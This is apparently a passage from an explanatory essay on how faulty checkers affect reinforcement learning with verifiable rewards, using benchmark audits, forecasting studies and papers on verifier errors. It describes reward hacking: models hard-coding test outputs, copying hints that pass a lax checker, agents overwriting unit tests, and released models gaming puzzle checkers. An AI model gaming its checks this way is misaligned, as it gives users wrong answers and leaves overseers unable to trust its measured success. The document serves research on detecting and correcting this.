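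The argument about checked rewards still holds in Turner's terms, but as a claim about processes. When a model earns reward by answering a disputed question correctly, training strengthens whatever process led to the answer. That process could be a habit of working out the facts and reporting them, which would work just as well on a history question, or a habit of working out what this particular checker accepts.

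## What a checker's verdict establishes

The first premise is that the reward depends on the fact and not on what anyone believes about it. Several steps separate the fact from the reward. For the bridge that opened in 1911, someone looks up the year and types it into an answer key. A program extracts a year from the model's answer and compares it with the key. A reward function then turns the verdict, match or no match, into a number such as 1 or 0.

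A mistake at any step can mean that the reward no longer depends on the fact. If the bridge opened in 1911 but the person who typed the key believed, like the rater, that it opened in 1913, then the answer 1911 earns 0 and 1913 earns 1. On that question the checked reward reflects a person's belief, as a rating does, except that the person recorded the belief before training began.

### Five checkers

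Checkers differ in what a pass establishes and in where a person's belief can affect it.

| Checker | What a pass establishes | Where a person's belief can enter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof assistant | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Translating the intended theorem into the formal statement |
| Answer key | The extracted answer matches the stored one | Writing the stored answer |
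| Unit tests | The program behaved as expected on the tested inputs | Choosing the inputs and the expected results |
| Resolved forecast | Some source recorded that the event happened, as the question defines it | Wording the question, reporting the event, reading the reports |
| Laboratory measurement | The instrument gave this reading for this sample | Deciding what the reading means |

A proof assistant such as Lean has the closest link between verdict and truth. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so a confident but invalid argument earns nothing. However, a person or another model has to translate the theorem into Lean's language, and the translation can be wrong. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 gives 0, and the claim that a − b + b always equals a is false for natural numbers. Translation errors that make a statement too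 easy to prove matter more for training. If a translation assumes that x is a natural number smaller than 0, Lean will accept a short proof of anything about x, because no such x exists. The proof is valid, but it has no bearing on the theorem the translator intended.

A function that gives the right answer for the inputs 0, 1 and 10 but returns 7 for every other input passes all of Lambert's Fibonacci unit tests.

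Suppose a model proposes molecules that should bind to a protein. A robot mixes each molecule with the protein and a dye that glows when the molecule binds, and the model is rewarded if the glow is bright enough. Nobody's opinion of a molecule can change the reading, so the reward doesn't depend on raters' false beliefs about chemistry. It still depends on the assumption that a glow means binding, so the model would also be rewarded for a molecule that glows by itself without binding.

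### What audits of test suites found

The best-documented errors in checkers come from programming benchmarks, which test models' code in the same way as a training reward based on tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets a bug description and the unfixed code, and passes if its change satisfies tests that it never sees. The 500 problems came from a 2024 review in which three software engineers independently checked each of 1,699 candidates to remove those with faulty tests or unclear descriptions.

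OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, covering the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, requiring implementation details that a correct solution need not share. In 18.8%, they were too wide, testing for features that the description never mentioned.

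One problem asked for a diagram-drawing tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Another problem came from a code change that fixed three bugs. The description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three.

A failure on such a problem doesn't show that the code is wrong, and a pass may depend on something other than skill. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning recalled that a later version of the software had introduced it. The correct answer for that detail was a decision by the original programmers, so a model that had read about it in training had an advantage over one that only understood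 the bug.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which the auditors chose because a model kept failing them. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500 in the whole benchmark. Choosing problems this way picks up faulty tests that reject correct code, because they make a model fail, but tends to miss faulty tests that pass wrong code, because they help it succeed. The audit therefore gives almost no information about how common accepted errors are, meaning wrong answers that the checker passes.

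OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, then audited it too. According to NeuronFeed, an AI news outlet, the audit found that about 30% of the 731 public tasks (roughly 220) were broken, again partly because of overly strict tests. Both benchmarks had received more expert attention than most training sets do.

Large training sets usually depend on automatic checks. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) built a key of 52,183 questions and answers from news articles. One language model wrote the questions, another filtered them, and a third judged whether the trained model's answer meant the same as the stored one. In manual checks, this judge was accurate in at least 95% of cases. To test the key, they gave a model the source article with each question, and its answer matched the key 95% of the time. That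 figure measures agreement between the key and the article, so the test would not reveal errors that the key took from the article.

### Rewards from events that have already happened

Forecasting checks a model's answers most directly against the world. The model estimates the probability of an event from what was known on some date, and its reward depends on whether the event happened. A rater on that date could only have guessed. A question is disputed whenever expert opinion at the time turned out wrong, so forecasting can supply many of the disputed questions that school arithmetic lacks.

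Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, generated 5,120 yes-or-no training questions from news published before a cutoff date. A separate language model, which they did not train, then read later news and decided each outcome. They argue that because this resolver never saw the forecasts, its mistakes add only noise. That holds if the mistakes are unpredictable. But if the press repeatedly reports some kind of event too early, or the resolver regularly misreads some kind of announcement, a forecasting model can learn the pattern of errors just as it can learn a rater's false belief.

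The wording of a question also determines what its outcome establishes. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) includes a question on whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire before March 1, 2026. Informal understandings and unilateral pauses don't count, and official sources or major news outlets must confirm the document. If the fighting stopped without a signed agreement, the correct forecast would still be "no". The verdict establishes whether those sources confirmed a signed document, which may not be what a user means by a ceasefire.

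Training on past events can also leak the answer. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that resolved questions may already appear in a model's pretraining text, so the model can recall the outcome instead of predicting it. Chandak and colleagues found that more than 40% of their selected questions contained the answer, even though they had told the question-writing model to avoid this. When they trained on unfiltered questions, the model became worse at forecasting. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids most of these problems by asking about unresolved events and giving the reward once the outcomes are known. Over eight days of such training, accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally rose.

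### Why one outcome says little about a probability

Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance and the event happens. The outcome is compatible with 70%, and with 20% and 95% as well. The reward therefore needs a rule for scoring probabilities against outcomes. A common choice is the negative Brier score,

$$S(p, y) = -(p - y)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. It belongs to the strictly proper scoring rules. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, define these by a condition on averages. If the event's true probability is $q$, a forecaster who reports $p$ can expect a score of $q\,S(p, 1) + (1 - q)\,S(p, 0)$. The rule is strictly proper if this average is highest at $p = q$ and lower for every other report.

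On a single question, the better forecaster often scores worse. Say the true probability is 70%, and one forecaster reports 70% and another 80%. If the event happens, their penalties are 0.09 and 0.04 respectively, and if it doesn't, they are 0.49 and 0.64. The worse forecaster therefore earns more reward seven times out of ten. The better one leads by an average of only 0.01 per question, and it would take about 340 independent questions of this kind for that lead to reach twice its standard error. In the invented example with a total training strength of 100, a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by only about 2.7.

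Chandak and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid yes-or-no questions, where poor reasoning still gets reinforced about half the time. They ask for names and places instead, such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister, because lucky guesses are much rarer on such questions.

The last step, turning the verdict into a number, can also go wrong, even when every outcome is correct. When the model forecasts probabilities, GRPO can distort the scores by dividing them by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the true probability is 80%, and half of a model's forecasts are 70% and half are 90%. Both are equally far off, so a proper score should favour neither. If the event happens, the 90% forecast scores 0.08 better, and if it doesn't, the 70% forecast scores 0.32 better. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, these gains cancel. After the division, however, the better half of the group always gets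 +1 and the worse half −1, whatever the size of the difference. The 90% forecast therefore gets +1 eight times out of ten and −1 the other two, so the update pushes the model towards 90%, and then, by the same arithmetic, towards certainty.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, saw this in a 14-billion-parameter model trained on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, although this version sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Ye and colleagues extended the mathematics to questions with more than two possible outcomes and confirmed the effect in controlled runs, where keeping the division made the probabilities worse but left the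 accuracy of the model's top choice about the same.

The choice of proper rule also matters. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* compares five of them, using the same model, settings and 7,076 training questions. The Brier-trained model had the best Brier score on 965 new questions (0.165, against 0.186 before training), while the log-trained model's probabilities matched the observed frequencies most closely. Each rule had only one training run, so small differences between the rules may be chance. A rule that ignores probability does worse. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the model's stated confidence became so unreliable that the model scored below one that always claims zero confidence.

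### What forecast training achieved

The training in *Future-as-Label* improved a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions that people wrote for the forecasting site Metaculus. The untrained model was barely better than always answering 50%, which would score 0.25. A model about seven times larger scored 0.211 without the training.

Ye and colleagues trained a model to search for evidence and weigh it, using 1,028 Polymarket events at several dates each. On 230 later events, its top choice was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6% before training. To find where the gain came from, they had other models forecast from the articles that the trained and untrained models had collected. The trained model's articles led to slightly better forecasts, by 0.011 to 0.016 on a Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the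 untrained one by about 0.06. It was 0.035 better with no articles, so it had partly learned which probabilities to give by default.

Crowds still forecast better than the trained models. On the 1,265 test questions in the 2025 Polymarket work, the combined forecasts of seven runs scored 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market price (lower is better). The model that Ye and colleagues trained gave the actual outcome, on a geometric average, about two thirds of the probability the crowd gave it. In both cases, a human-belief simulator that copied the crowd would have beaten the trained model.

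### Measuring a checker before training

Before any model trains against a checker, a developer can look for wrong answers that the checker accepts. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, does this with fuzzing, a technique software engineers use to find faults in a program by running it on large numbers of odd inputs. The fuzzer generates deliberately wrong answers, such as a solution that mentions the right number but concludes with another, or a program that prints the expected result without computing it. Each answer goes to two checkers, one with a known bug and one with stricter rules. A checker's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it passes.

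Over ten runs, the buggy checkers passed 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls (structured requests to other software) and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict versions passed none. The mathematics checker initially passed 100 of 120 wrong answers. When the stricter rules were added one at a time, requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28, rejecting contradictory final answers made no further difference, and comparing numbers more tightly removed the rest. In 94 of 100 trials, a blind search through a fixed set of answer templates needed at most two tries to find a wrong answer that the buggy mathematics checker accepted. Models in training do learn to exploit flaws like these in checkers.

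Ray planted those bugs, so the high rates don't describe the checkers that developers use. Tests on existing software gave milder results. The open-source checker math-verify passed 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right value but lacked the marked final answer that Ray's rules demand, so whether passing them was an error depends on those rules. A checker built on the algebra library SymPy passed none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 answers in the full set, while math-verify could read 90. A third program, jsonschema, passed none of 80 wrong tool calls, because it failed to parse any of them. Reports of a false-positive rate should therefore include the share of answers that the checker could read and the share of correct answers that it rejected.

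The strict checker also only approximates correctness, and the fuzzer produces only the kinds of mistake its author thought of. A model in training may make different mistakes. To estimate the rate for a particular model, a developer would have to sample that model's answers, have someone grade them independently, and repeat this as training changes what the model writes.

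## The objection that the checker, not reality, defines success

The buggy mathematics checker in Ray's tests passed most of the wrong answers, and in training each one it passed would have received the same reward as a correct answer. An objection to the whole argument for checked rewards starts from this problem.

1. Correctness can influence training only through the reward.
2. The reward depends only on the checker's verdict.
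3. The checker passes some wrong answers.
4. A correct answer and an accepted error therefore earn the same reward.
5. So where one learner gives the correct answer and another gives an accepted error, the reward does not favour the learner that is right.

Rewarding whatever passes the checker benefits the *acceptance-tracker*, a learner whose answers vary with what the checker accepts, whether or not they are right. Lambert's Fibonacci task shows how it differs from a truth-tracker. A truth-tracker writes a function that keeps adding the two previous numbers. An acceptance-tracker may write one that returns the expected results for the tested inputs, 0, 1 and 10, and nonsense for the rest. Both programs pass. If the developer adds a test for the input 20, the acceptance-tracker adds a line that returns 6,765, while the truth-tracker's program stays the same.

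Facts still affect the reward, since a program that returns 54 for the input 10 fails regardless of what anyone believes. Even a faulty checker can therefore penalise a human-belief simulator on a disputed question. The objection is that the learner that outscores the simulator may not be the truth-tracker.

The truth-tracker can also do no better than tie on the faulty questions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training questions have an easy wrong answer that the checker passes, and both learners can properly solve 80% of the questions. The truth-tracker earns an average of 0.80. The acceptance-tracker gives the easy wrong answer on the 100 faulty questions, solves 80% of the other 900, and earns 0.82. With the training strength of 100 from the earlier example, that gap multiplies the acceptance-tracker's odds by about 7.4.

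### The operators and the webcam

Yudkowsky made a more general version of this point in item 18 of the MIRI list, shortly before his remark about reality hitting back. A system whose operators issue its reward can get a high reward by doing what they wanted, but also by deceiving them, corrupting them, or replacing them with something else that issues the reward. The signal looks the same in each case, so Yudkowsky says it is "not a ground truth about alignment". He adds that this would be true even if training worked perfectly and the system ended up wanting exactly what the reward measures.

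In item 19, Yudkowsky extends the point to every kind of signal. He argues that nobody knows how to use losses, sensory inputs or rewards to direct a system at particular things in the world, as opposed to "relatively shallow functions of the sense data and reward". For example, he says nobody can write down a function of a webcam's picture that picks out only worlds that are safe for the people outside the frame. He allows that a system's goals might come to concern the world by accident, as human goals partly do.

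Both items concern the goals of very powerful systems, and the remedies he rules out fail because such a system could take control of its reward. The objection to checkers doesn't depend on a system that powerful. A wrong program can pass the Fibonacci checker without anyone deceiving it or taking control of it, because the checker works exactly as its author wrote it and tests only three inputs. The claim in item 21 that reality corrects false beliefs doesn't show that training favours the truth-tracker either. A model that trains against tests gets feedback on its beliefs about the tests as well as about programs, and an acceptance-tracker needs accurate beliefs about the tests.

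Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement-learning agents, applied the same concern to Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees with them that powerful future AI will consist of reinforcement-learning agents, but strongly disagrees that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make such agents follow commands or care about people. In one of his examples, an agent rewarded for passing unit tests can earn the reward by replacing the tests with code that always returns "true".

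Silver and Sutton would let the user's feedback adjust how the reward combines its signals. Byrnes finds their description vague, but takes it to mean that a small learner inside the reward function sets the weights on perhaps a hundred measurements, such as body mass index, company profits and "likes". He argues that if every setting of the weights rewards something harmful when an agent pursues it hard enough, a better way of choosing the weights does not help.

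Developers can watch the agent for behaviour they didn't want and change the reward or the environment. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time, but to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat the developers' corrections as one more obstacle. His prediction is about agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning, not current language models, whose behaviour comes mostly from imitating human text. Even with current models, though, developers can correct only the errors they notice among those the checker accepts.

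### Reward can rise while correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) state the objection mathematically in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They sort a model's possible answers into correct answers $G$, accepted errors $H$ (which they call hacks) and rejected answers $N$, and write $p_G$, $p_H$ and $p_N$ for the model's probability of giving each sort. They assume that the checker never rejects a correct answer. Two numbers describe the state of training. The acceptance $p = p_G + p_H$ is the probability that the checker passes an answer, which is also the average reward. The hacked share $q = p_H / p$ is the fraction of passing answers that are wrong.

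They model training as a gradient flow, in which the parameters move continuously in the direction that raises acceptance fastest, with no sampling noise. Acceptance therefore never falls. The hacked share can rise or fall, because the reward depends on the acceptance rate $p$ and not on how $p$ divides between correct answers and errors.

Since $p_G = p(1-q)$, the rate at which correctness changes is

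$$\dot{p}_G = (1-q)\,\dot{p} - p\,\dot{q}$$

where a dot marks the rate of change during training. The first term is the correctness gained because the checker passes more answers. The second is the correctness lost because more of the passing answers are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that training reaches a later point with higher reward and lower correctness than some earlier point exactly when $p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$ at some moment along the way.

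An invented example shows the size of the effect.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Accepted errors | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Rejected answers | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Acceptance, which is the average reward | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Hacked share | 0.08 | 0.31 |

Greater acceptance alone would have raised correctness by about 0.12, but the shift towards errors lowered it by about 0.17. A developer who watches only the reward sees it rise from 0.65 to 0.80, while users get fewer right answers. Nearly a third of the answers that pass are wrong, up from one in thirteen.

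Reward ties alone do not produce this result. Natural gradient preserves the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers, so correctness could only improve. Ordinary gradient ascent can shift that ratio, as in the earlier example of a tie.

### When accepted errors gain on correct answers

The simplest policy has one question, one answer of each sort, and a separate adjustable number for each answer. The probability of an answer is its exponential divided by the sum of all three:

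$$p_G = \frac{e^{\theta_G}}{e^{\theta_G} + e^{\theta_H} + e^{\theta_N}}$$

Raising $\theta_G$ slightly increases $p_G$ at the rate $p_G(1 - p_G)$ and decreases $p_H$ at the rate $p_G\,p_H$. Its net effect on acceptance is therefore $p_G(1 - p_G - p_H)$, or $p_G(1-p)$. By the same reasoning, the effect of raising $\theta_H$ is $p_H(1-p)$. Gradient ascent moves each number at a rate equal to its effect on acceptance. The log odds of an error against a correct answer are $\log(p_H/p_G) = \theta_H - \theta_G$, so they change at the rate

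$$(1-p)(p_H - p_G)$$

This is positive when $p_H > p_G$, or equivalently $q > \tfrac{1}{2}$. Whichever accepted answer starts ahead extends its lead for as long as the model still gives rejected answers, because the policy produces it more often and it therefore receives more of the reinforcement.

With the starting figures from the invented example, 0.60 and 0.05, the log odds of an error fall at a rate of 0.35 × 0.55, or about 0.19. Correctness would rise from the start under this policy, so the decline in the table can occur only if something links the answers.

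In a neural network, shared parameters link them, and an update that makes one answer more likely changes the probability of others. To handle this, Moya and colleagues use the average score of each group, $\bar{s}_G$, $\bar{s}_H$ and $\bar{s}_N$, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability. It points in the direction that raises the group's probability by the largest proportion. The log odds of an error change at a rate equal to the reward gradient multiplied, as a dot product, by $\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G$. The reward gradient is itself $p(1-p)$ times the vector $\bar{s}_G + q(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G) - \bar{s}_N$. Multiplying out gives the condition for the hacked share to grow:

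$$(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) \;+\; q\,\lVert \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G \rVert^2 \;>\; 0$$

The second term, hack bias, is never negative. Wrong answers that the checker accepts contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of the model's answers, so the gradient favours them more strongly as they become more common, which creates a feedback loop.

The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, can have either sign. It is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours errors over correct answers. Suppose most rejected programs crash. An update that teaches a model to avoid crashes makes correct programs more likely, and may help a program that prints the expected output even more, since such a program has little that could crash. Leakage is negative if most rejected programs instead fail through careless reasoning,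 because an update towards careful reasoning helps correct programs and does little for the ones that print the expected output.

With separate parameters, leakage is −1 and the squared distance is 2, so the condition becomes $-1 + 2q > 0$, which is again $q > \tfrac{1}{2}$. With shared parameters, the threshold can be anywhere, including below 0, where errors gain whatever the starting share, or above 1, where they never gain.

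Moya and colleagues tested the condition in a contextual bandit, a simplified training problem in which the policy picks one answer per prompt from a fixed list. They used eight prompts, each with 16 correct answers, 16 accepted errors and 16 rejected answers, and a policy with four parameters that all the answers share. Every run started with an acceptance rate of two thirds. Their formulas give the leakage and bias at the start of each run.

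| Starting hacked share | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correctness during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | rose throughout |
| 0.3 | −1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | rose, then fell |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | +1.0 | fell throughout |
| 0.3 | +1 | 1.2 | +2.2 | rose briefly, then fell |
| 0.3 | −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | rose throughout |

The three runs that started with a share of 0.3 differ only in the features of the rejected answers, which receive no reward. So a developer could not have predicted the result from the proportions of correct and wrong answers alone. Replacing the four parameters with a small neural network gave the same pattern across the three starting shares.

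Real language models learn from samples in finite steps. To test whether the effect persists under these conditions, Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, with GRPO. Each prompt gives a rule for replacing digits with pairs of digits, and the model has to convert six digits into a twelve-digit answer. The checker looks only at the last two digits. Every prompt also contains a hint whose last two digits are right and whose first ten are wrong, so copying the hint earns full reward. Over 20 rounds, in which the model produced 320 answers, the share of test answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same happened in all five runs with different random seeds.

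Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers had fine-tuned the model on demonstrations that included copying the hint, and accepted errors were already ahead of correct answers, at 39.1% against 30.5%. In a second mixture of demonstrations, errors led by 49.2% to 31.2%, and correctness ended at 0.5%. The experiment shows how fast a small lead can grow, but it does not show that a model would discover the shortcut on its own, and it includes no run in which correct answers started ahead.

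### What a complete training log leaves open

A developer who suspects that the checker accepted wrong answers might look for them in the training log. Moya and colleagues define a log that contains every prompt, answer and verdict, the parameters and gradients at every step, and anything computable from these, but no information about correctness beyond the verdicts. They prove three limits on what anyone can do with it.

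The log cannot guarantee that errors will be detected. Imagine two worlds with the same checker, starting model and random choices. Every answer that the checker passes is correct in one world, but some are wrong in the other. Training starts identically in both, and at each step the model gives the same answers, receives the same verdicts and is updated in the same way, so the two logs are identical. An alarm that reads only the log must therefore ring in both worlds or in neither. The two SmartVault worlds with identical footage present the same problem, with a camera in place of the log.

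Even a developer who knows that some accepted answers are wrong cannot guarantee identifying which ones. If some accepted answers are labelled correct and the rest wrong, reversing every label gives a second version that also contains errors and fits the log equally well. Any conclusion a monitor reaches about a given accepted answer is wrong in one of the two versions, so in at least one of them the monitor's probability of error on that answer is 50% or more.

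*Selective control* means lowering the probability of accepted errors without lowering that of correct answers. Suppose an adjustment to training moves one group of accepted answers from 0.30 to 0.25 and the other from 0.30 to 0.35. This is selective control if the first group contains the errors, but if it contains the correct answers, the adjustment lowers their probability instead. No adjustment that relies only on the log can succeed in both cases.

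Moya and colleagues show that the KL penalty limits how far the probability of errors can move from its value in the reference model. If the divergence from the reference is 0.02, for example, the probability can change by at most 10 percentage points. But the penalty does not determine whether errors become more or less likely. If training has already made the model more accurate than the reference, pulling it back toward the reference can increase errors.

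The limits concern guarantees that hold for every labelling consistent with the verdicts, including the labelling on which 77 is not the sum of the primes below 20. Anyone who adds up the primes can rule that one out, and a programmer can tell that a function with three hard-coded outputs is not a Fibonacci program. Moya and colleagues accept that such knowledge of the task can exclude labellings and remove the obstacle, but their result is that it has to come from outside the log. Since the log includes the parameters, even a full reading of the network's internal state would not provide a guarantee without independent grounds for linking some part of that state to the truth.

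### Adding audits

Moya and colleagues then add the missing information in the form of audits. An audit takes an answer that the checker passed and reveals whether it is correct. The obvious use is to push the parameters in the direction that makes the audited errors less likely. Since all answers share parameters, this push can also make correct answers less likely. They therefore remove the part of the push that would affect acceptance, which they call projected audit correction:

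$$\dot{\theta} = g_R - \lambda\, P_\perp \nabla p_H$$

Here $g_R$ is the usual reward gradient, $\nabla p_H$ is the direction in which errors become more likely, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, and $P_\perp$ removes the part of a vector along $g_R$. The correction therefore does not change how fast acceptance grows at any given moment. Acceptance consists only of correct answers and accepted errors, so every error that the correction removes is replaced by a correct answer.

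They prove that errors fall and correct answers rise whenever the correction outweighs the pressure that the reward puts towards errors. If it stays strong enough throughout a period of training, the hacked share also obeys

$$q(t) \le c + \big(q(0) - c\big)\,e^{-\lambda\kappa t}, \qquad c = \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}$$

where $D$ is the greatest pressure towards errors during the period and $\kappa$ measures how effectively the correction acts. The bound moves from the starting share $q(0)$ towards $c$, which is lower when the correction is stronger relative to the pressure. With $D = 1$ and $\lambda\kappa = 5$, for instance, $c$ is 0.05. The theorem requires the audits to cover every error that the model has any probability of making, although partial coverage can work if the audited errors resemble the others closely enough that the push against them also reduces the rest.

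On the digit task, the model started at 30.5% correctness. GRPO raised this to 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited, but correctness fell to 2.2% without audits. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers gave 95.2% and cut the average number of audits per run from 293 to 72. The projection made less difference than the audits. Correctness reached 85.0% by the fifth round with the projection, against 65.6% for the unprojected correction, but the unprojected version finished slightly higher, at 98.4%.

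These audits were exact and easy to run because a program could compute the right twelve digits. Every accepted answer also had some chance of being audited, and the method guarantees nothing about types of answer that auditors never examine.

### Checkers that reject correct answers

Assuming that the checker passes every correct answer simplifies the analysis, because any fall in correctness must then come from rewarding errors and not from penalising right answers. Real checkers often reject correct answers. For example, the narrow tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified can reject correct code.

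A wrong entry in an answer key, such as the mistaken year for the bridge, also violates the assumption that the checker accepts every correct answer, and a model that tracks the truth loses reward there. The analysis by Moya and colleagues therefore fits checkers that are too lenient, such as a short list of tests, better than checkers that are mistaken. Relaxing the assumption strengthens the objection, because the remedy is weaker. The guarantee about audits no longer holds, since a correction could reduce accepted errors while the model also stops giving correct answers that the checker rejects. The limits on the training log remain, because the class of possible labellings only gets larger.

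How much these mistakes matter depends on whether a model can learn their pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a checker by its false-positive rate $\rho^+$, the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate $\rho^-$, the share of correct answers it rejects. Random mistakes multiply the training signal by $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. If a checker passes 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones at random, a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The gap is 0.7 instead of 1, but correct answers still earn more. A model can learn to trigger systematic mistakes but not random ones, so only systematic mistakes produce an acceptance-tracker.

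### With an exact checker, the two learners agree

The objection applies only if the checker accepts some wrong answers. If it passes all and only the correct answers, $H$ is empty and the hacked share is zero. The truth-tracker and the acceptance-tracker then give the same answers and earn the same reward, and both beat the human-belief simulator on every disputed question. If someone has translated a theorem correctly into Lean, for example, the objection gives no reason to doubt that the model's accepted proofs are correct.

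Few checkers are close to perfect. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the perfect verifier as an ideal that does not exist in practice, and examines which kinds of error still allow useful training. Even a perfect checker cannot show whether training has produced a truth-tracking learner or an approval-seeking one, since both give the same answers on the checked questions.

### A head start can decide the tie

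A model can favour correct or incorrect answers even when its training log carries no information about correctness, because it starts reinforcement learning with tendencies from its earlier training. The equations show that these tendencies can decide the outcome. In the policy with separate parameters, correct answers gain whenever they start ahead. In the bandit with a starting hacked share of 0.1, correctness rose throughout, although the checker rewarded errors equally.

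A careless version of the objection concludes that a faulty checker selects the acceptance-tracker. The best reply is that the premises show only that the reward does not select the truth-tracker. A pretrained model has probably read many more programs written to do a job than programs written only to pass a few tests. If it usually passes tests by writing working code, a lenient checker may do little harm.

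This reply depends, however, on the model being able to solve the problems. Suppose a model solves 60% of its problems and gives accepted errors on 5%, so its hacked share (the fraction of accepted answers that are errors) is about 0.08. On much harder problems it might solve only 2% while still giving accepted errors on 5%. The hacked share is now 0.71, and the policy with separate parameters would favour the errors. The share rises because the model solves fewer problems, not because it has become more inclined to cheat. GRPO strengthens the effect, because a lone accepted error in a group of rejected answers gets the same large advantage as a lone correct answer.

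Developers can try to give truth-tracking a head start, for example by fine-tuning on correct demonstrations before reinforcement learning begins. But then the truth-tracking comes from the demonstrations, or from human text in general, and the checked reward only preserves or amplifies it. That is still a benefit, but a smaller one than the original argument claimed.

### An audit is a better checker

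Audits do break the tie, and the 72 audits in the digit experiment show that a small number can be enough. They work by distinguishing answers that the original checker treats alike. Together, the checker and the audits amount to a stricter checker that examines some answers more closely and gives less reward for the errors it finds. The objection then applies to this stricter checker, which still accepts some errors, though fewer.

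*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which studies language models that grade answers against a list of criteria, describes this hierarchy. A cheap grader supplies the training reward, a stronger "golden" grader evaluates the results, and both only approximate an oracle that nobody can build. The two graders could therefore agree and both be wrong.

In practice, the regress need not go on forever. An auditor only has to recognise the errors the model actually makes, and can spend an hour on an answer that the checker scored in a second. Byrnes's worry about developers who patch what they notice still applies in a mild form, because any error that both the checker and the auditor miss keeps earning full reward.

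A human auditor can also reintroduce the problem of false beliefs. Suppose the bridge opened in 1911 and a lenient checker accepts any year between 1910 and 1915. An auditor who believes it opened in 1913 will mark 1911 as an error that the checker missed, and the correction will make the model less likely to give the true answer. An auditor who looks up the company's records will make the model more likely to give it.

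## What experiments with faulty checkers found

The equations don't settle whether a language model trained with a faulty checker learns the task or learns to exploit the checker's gap, and only training runs can answer that. Testing it requires two checkers. The model trains on the faulty one, while a stricter one scores the same answers without influencing the reward. If both scores rise together, the model is learning the task, but if only the faulty checker's score rises, it is learning what that checker accepts.

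### Rules and lists

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that described some trains and their cars and marked each train as eastbound or westbound. The models had to find a rule that explained the directions. In a simple case, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. The usual checker tests whether the answer gives the right direction for each train in the puzzle. An answer that merely lists "train0 goes east, train1 goes west" therefore also passes, although it states no rule that could be applied to other trains.

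To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues use *isomorphic perturbation testing*. They check the model's original answer again on a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name but colours and other properties stay the same. The rule about red cars still gives the right directions, but the list fails because the copy contains no train0. An answer that passes the original check and fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut. Some shortcuts looked like rules, such as one from GPT-5 in which a train goes east if it has the car named car0_1 or any of several other named cars.

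Renaming the trains distinguishes unusually clearly between a model that tracks what the checker accepts and one that tracks the truth. It changes which lists the checker would accept but not why the trains go east, so a list of train names fails while a correct rule still passes. The SmartVault test, by contrast, changes the fact and keeps the evidence the same. Renaming also separates exploitation from inability, because a model that misunderstands a puzzle usually writes a wrong rule, which fails both checks. The stricter checker would still accept an answer that described each eastbound train by its full combination of colours and shapes. That answer would still be a list, but only testing it on new trains would reveal this.

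Helff and colleagues ran the test on released models, with 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty.

| Model | Trained with RLVR? | Hardest tier solved | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | Presumably | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | Presumably | 8% | 0 |
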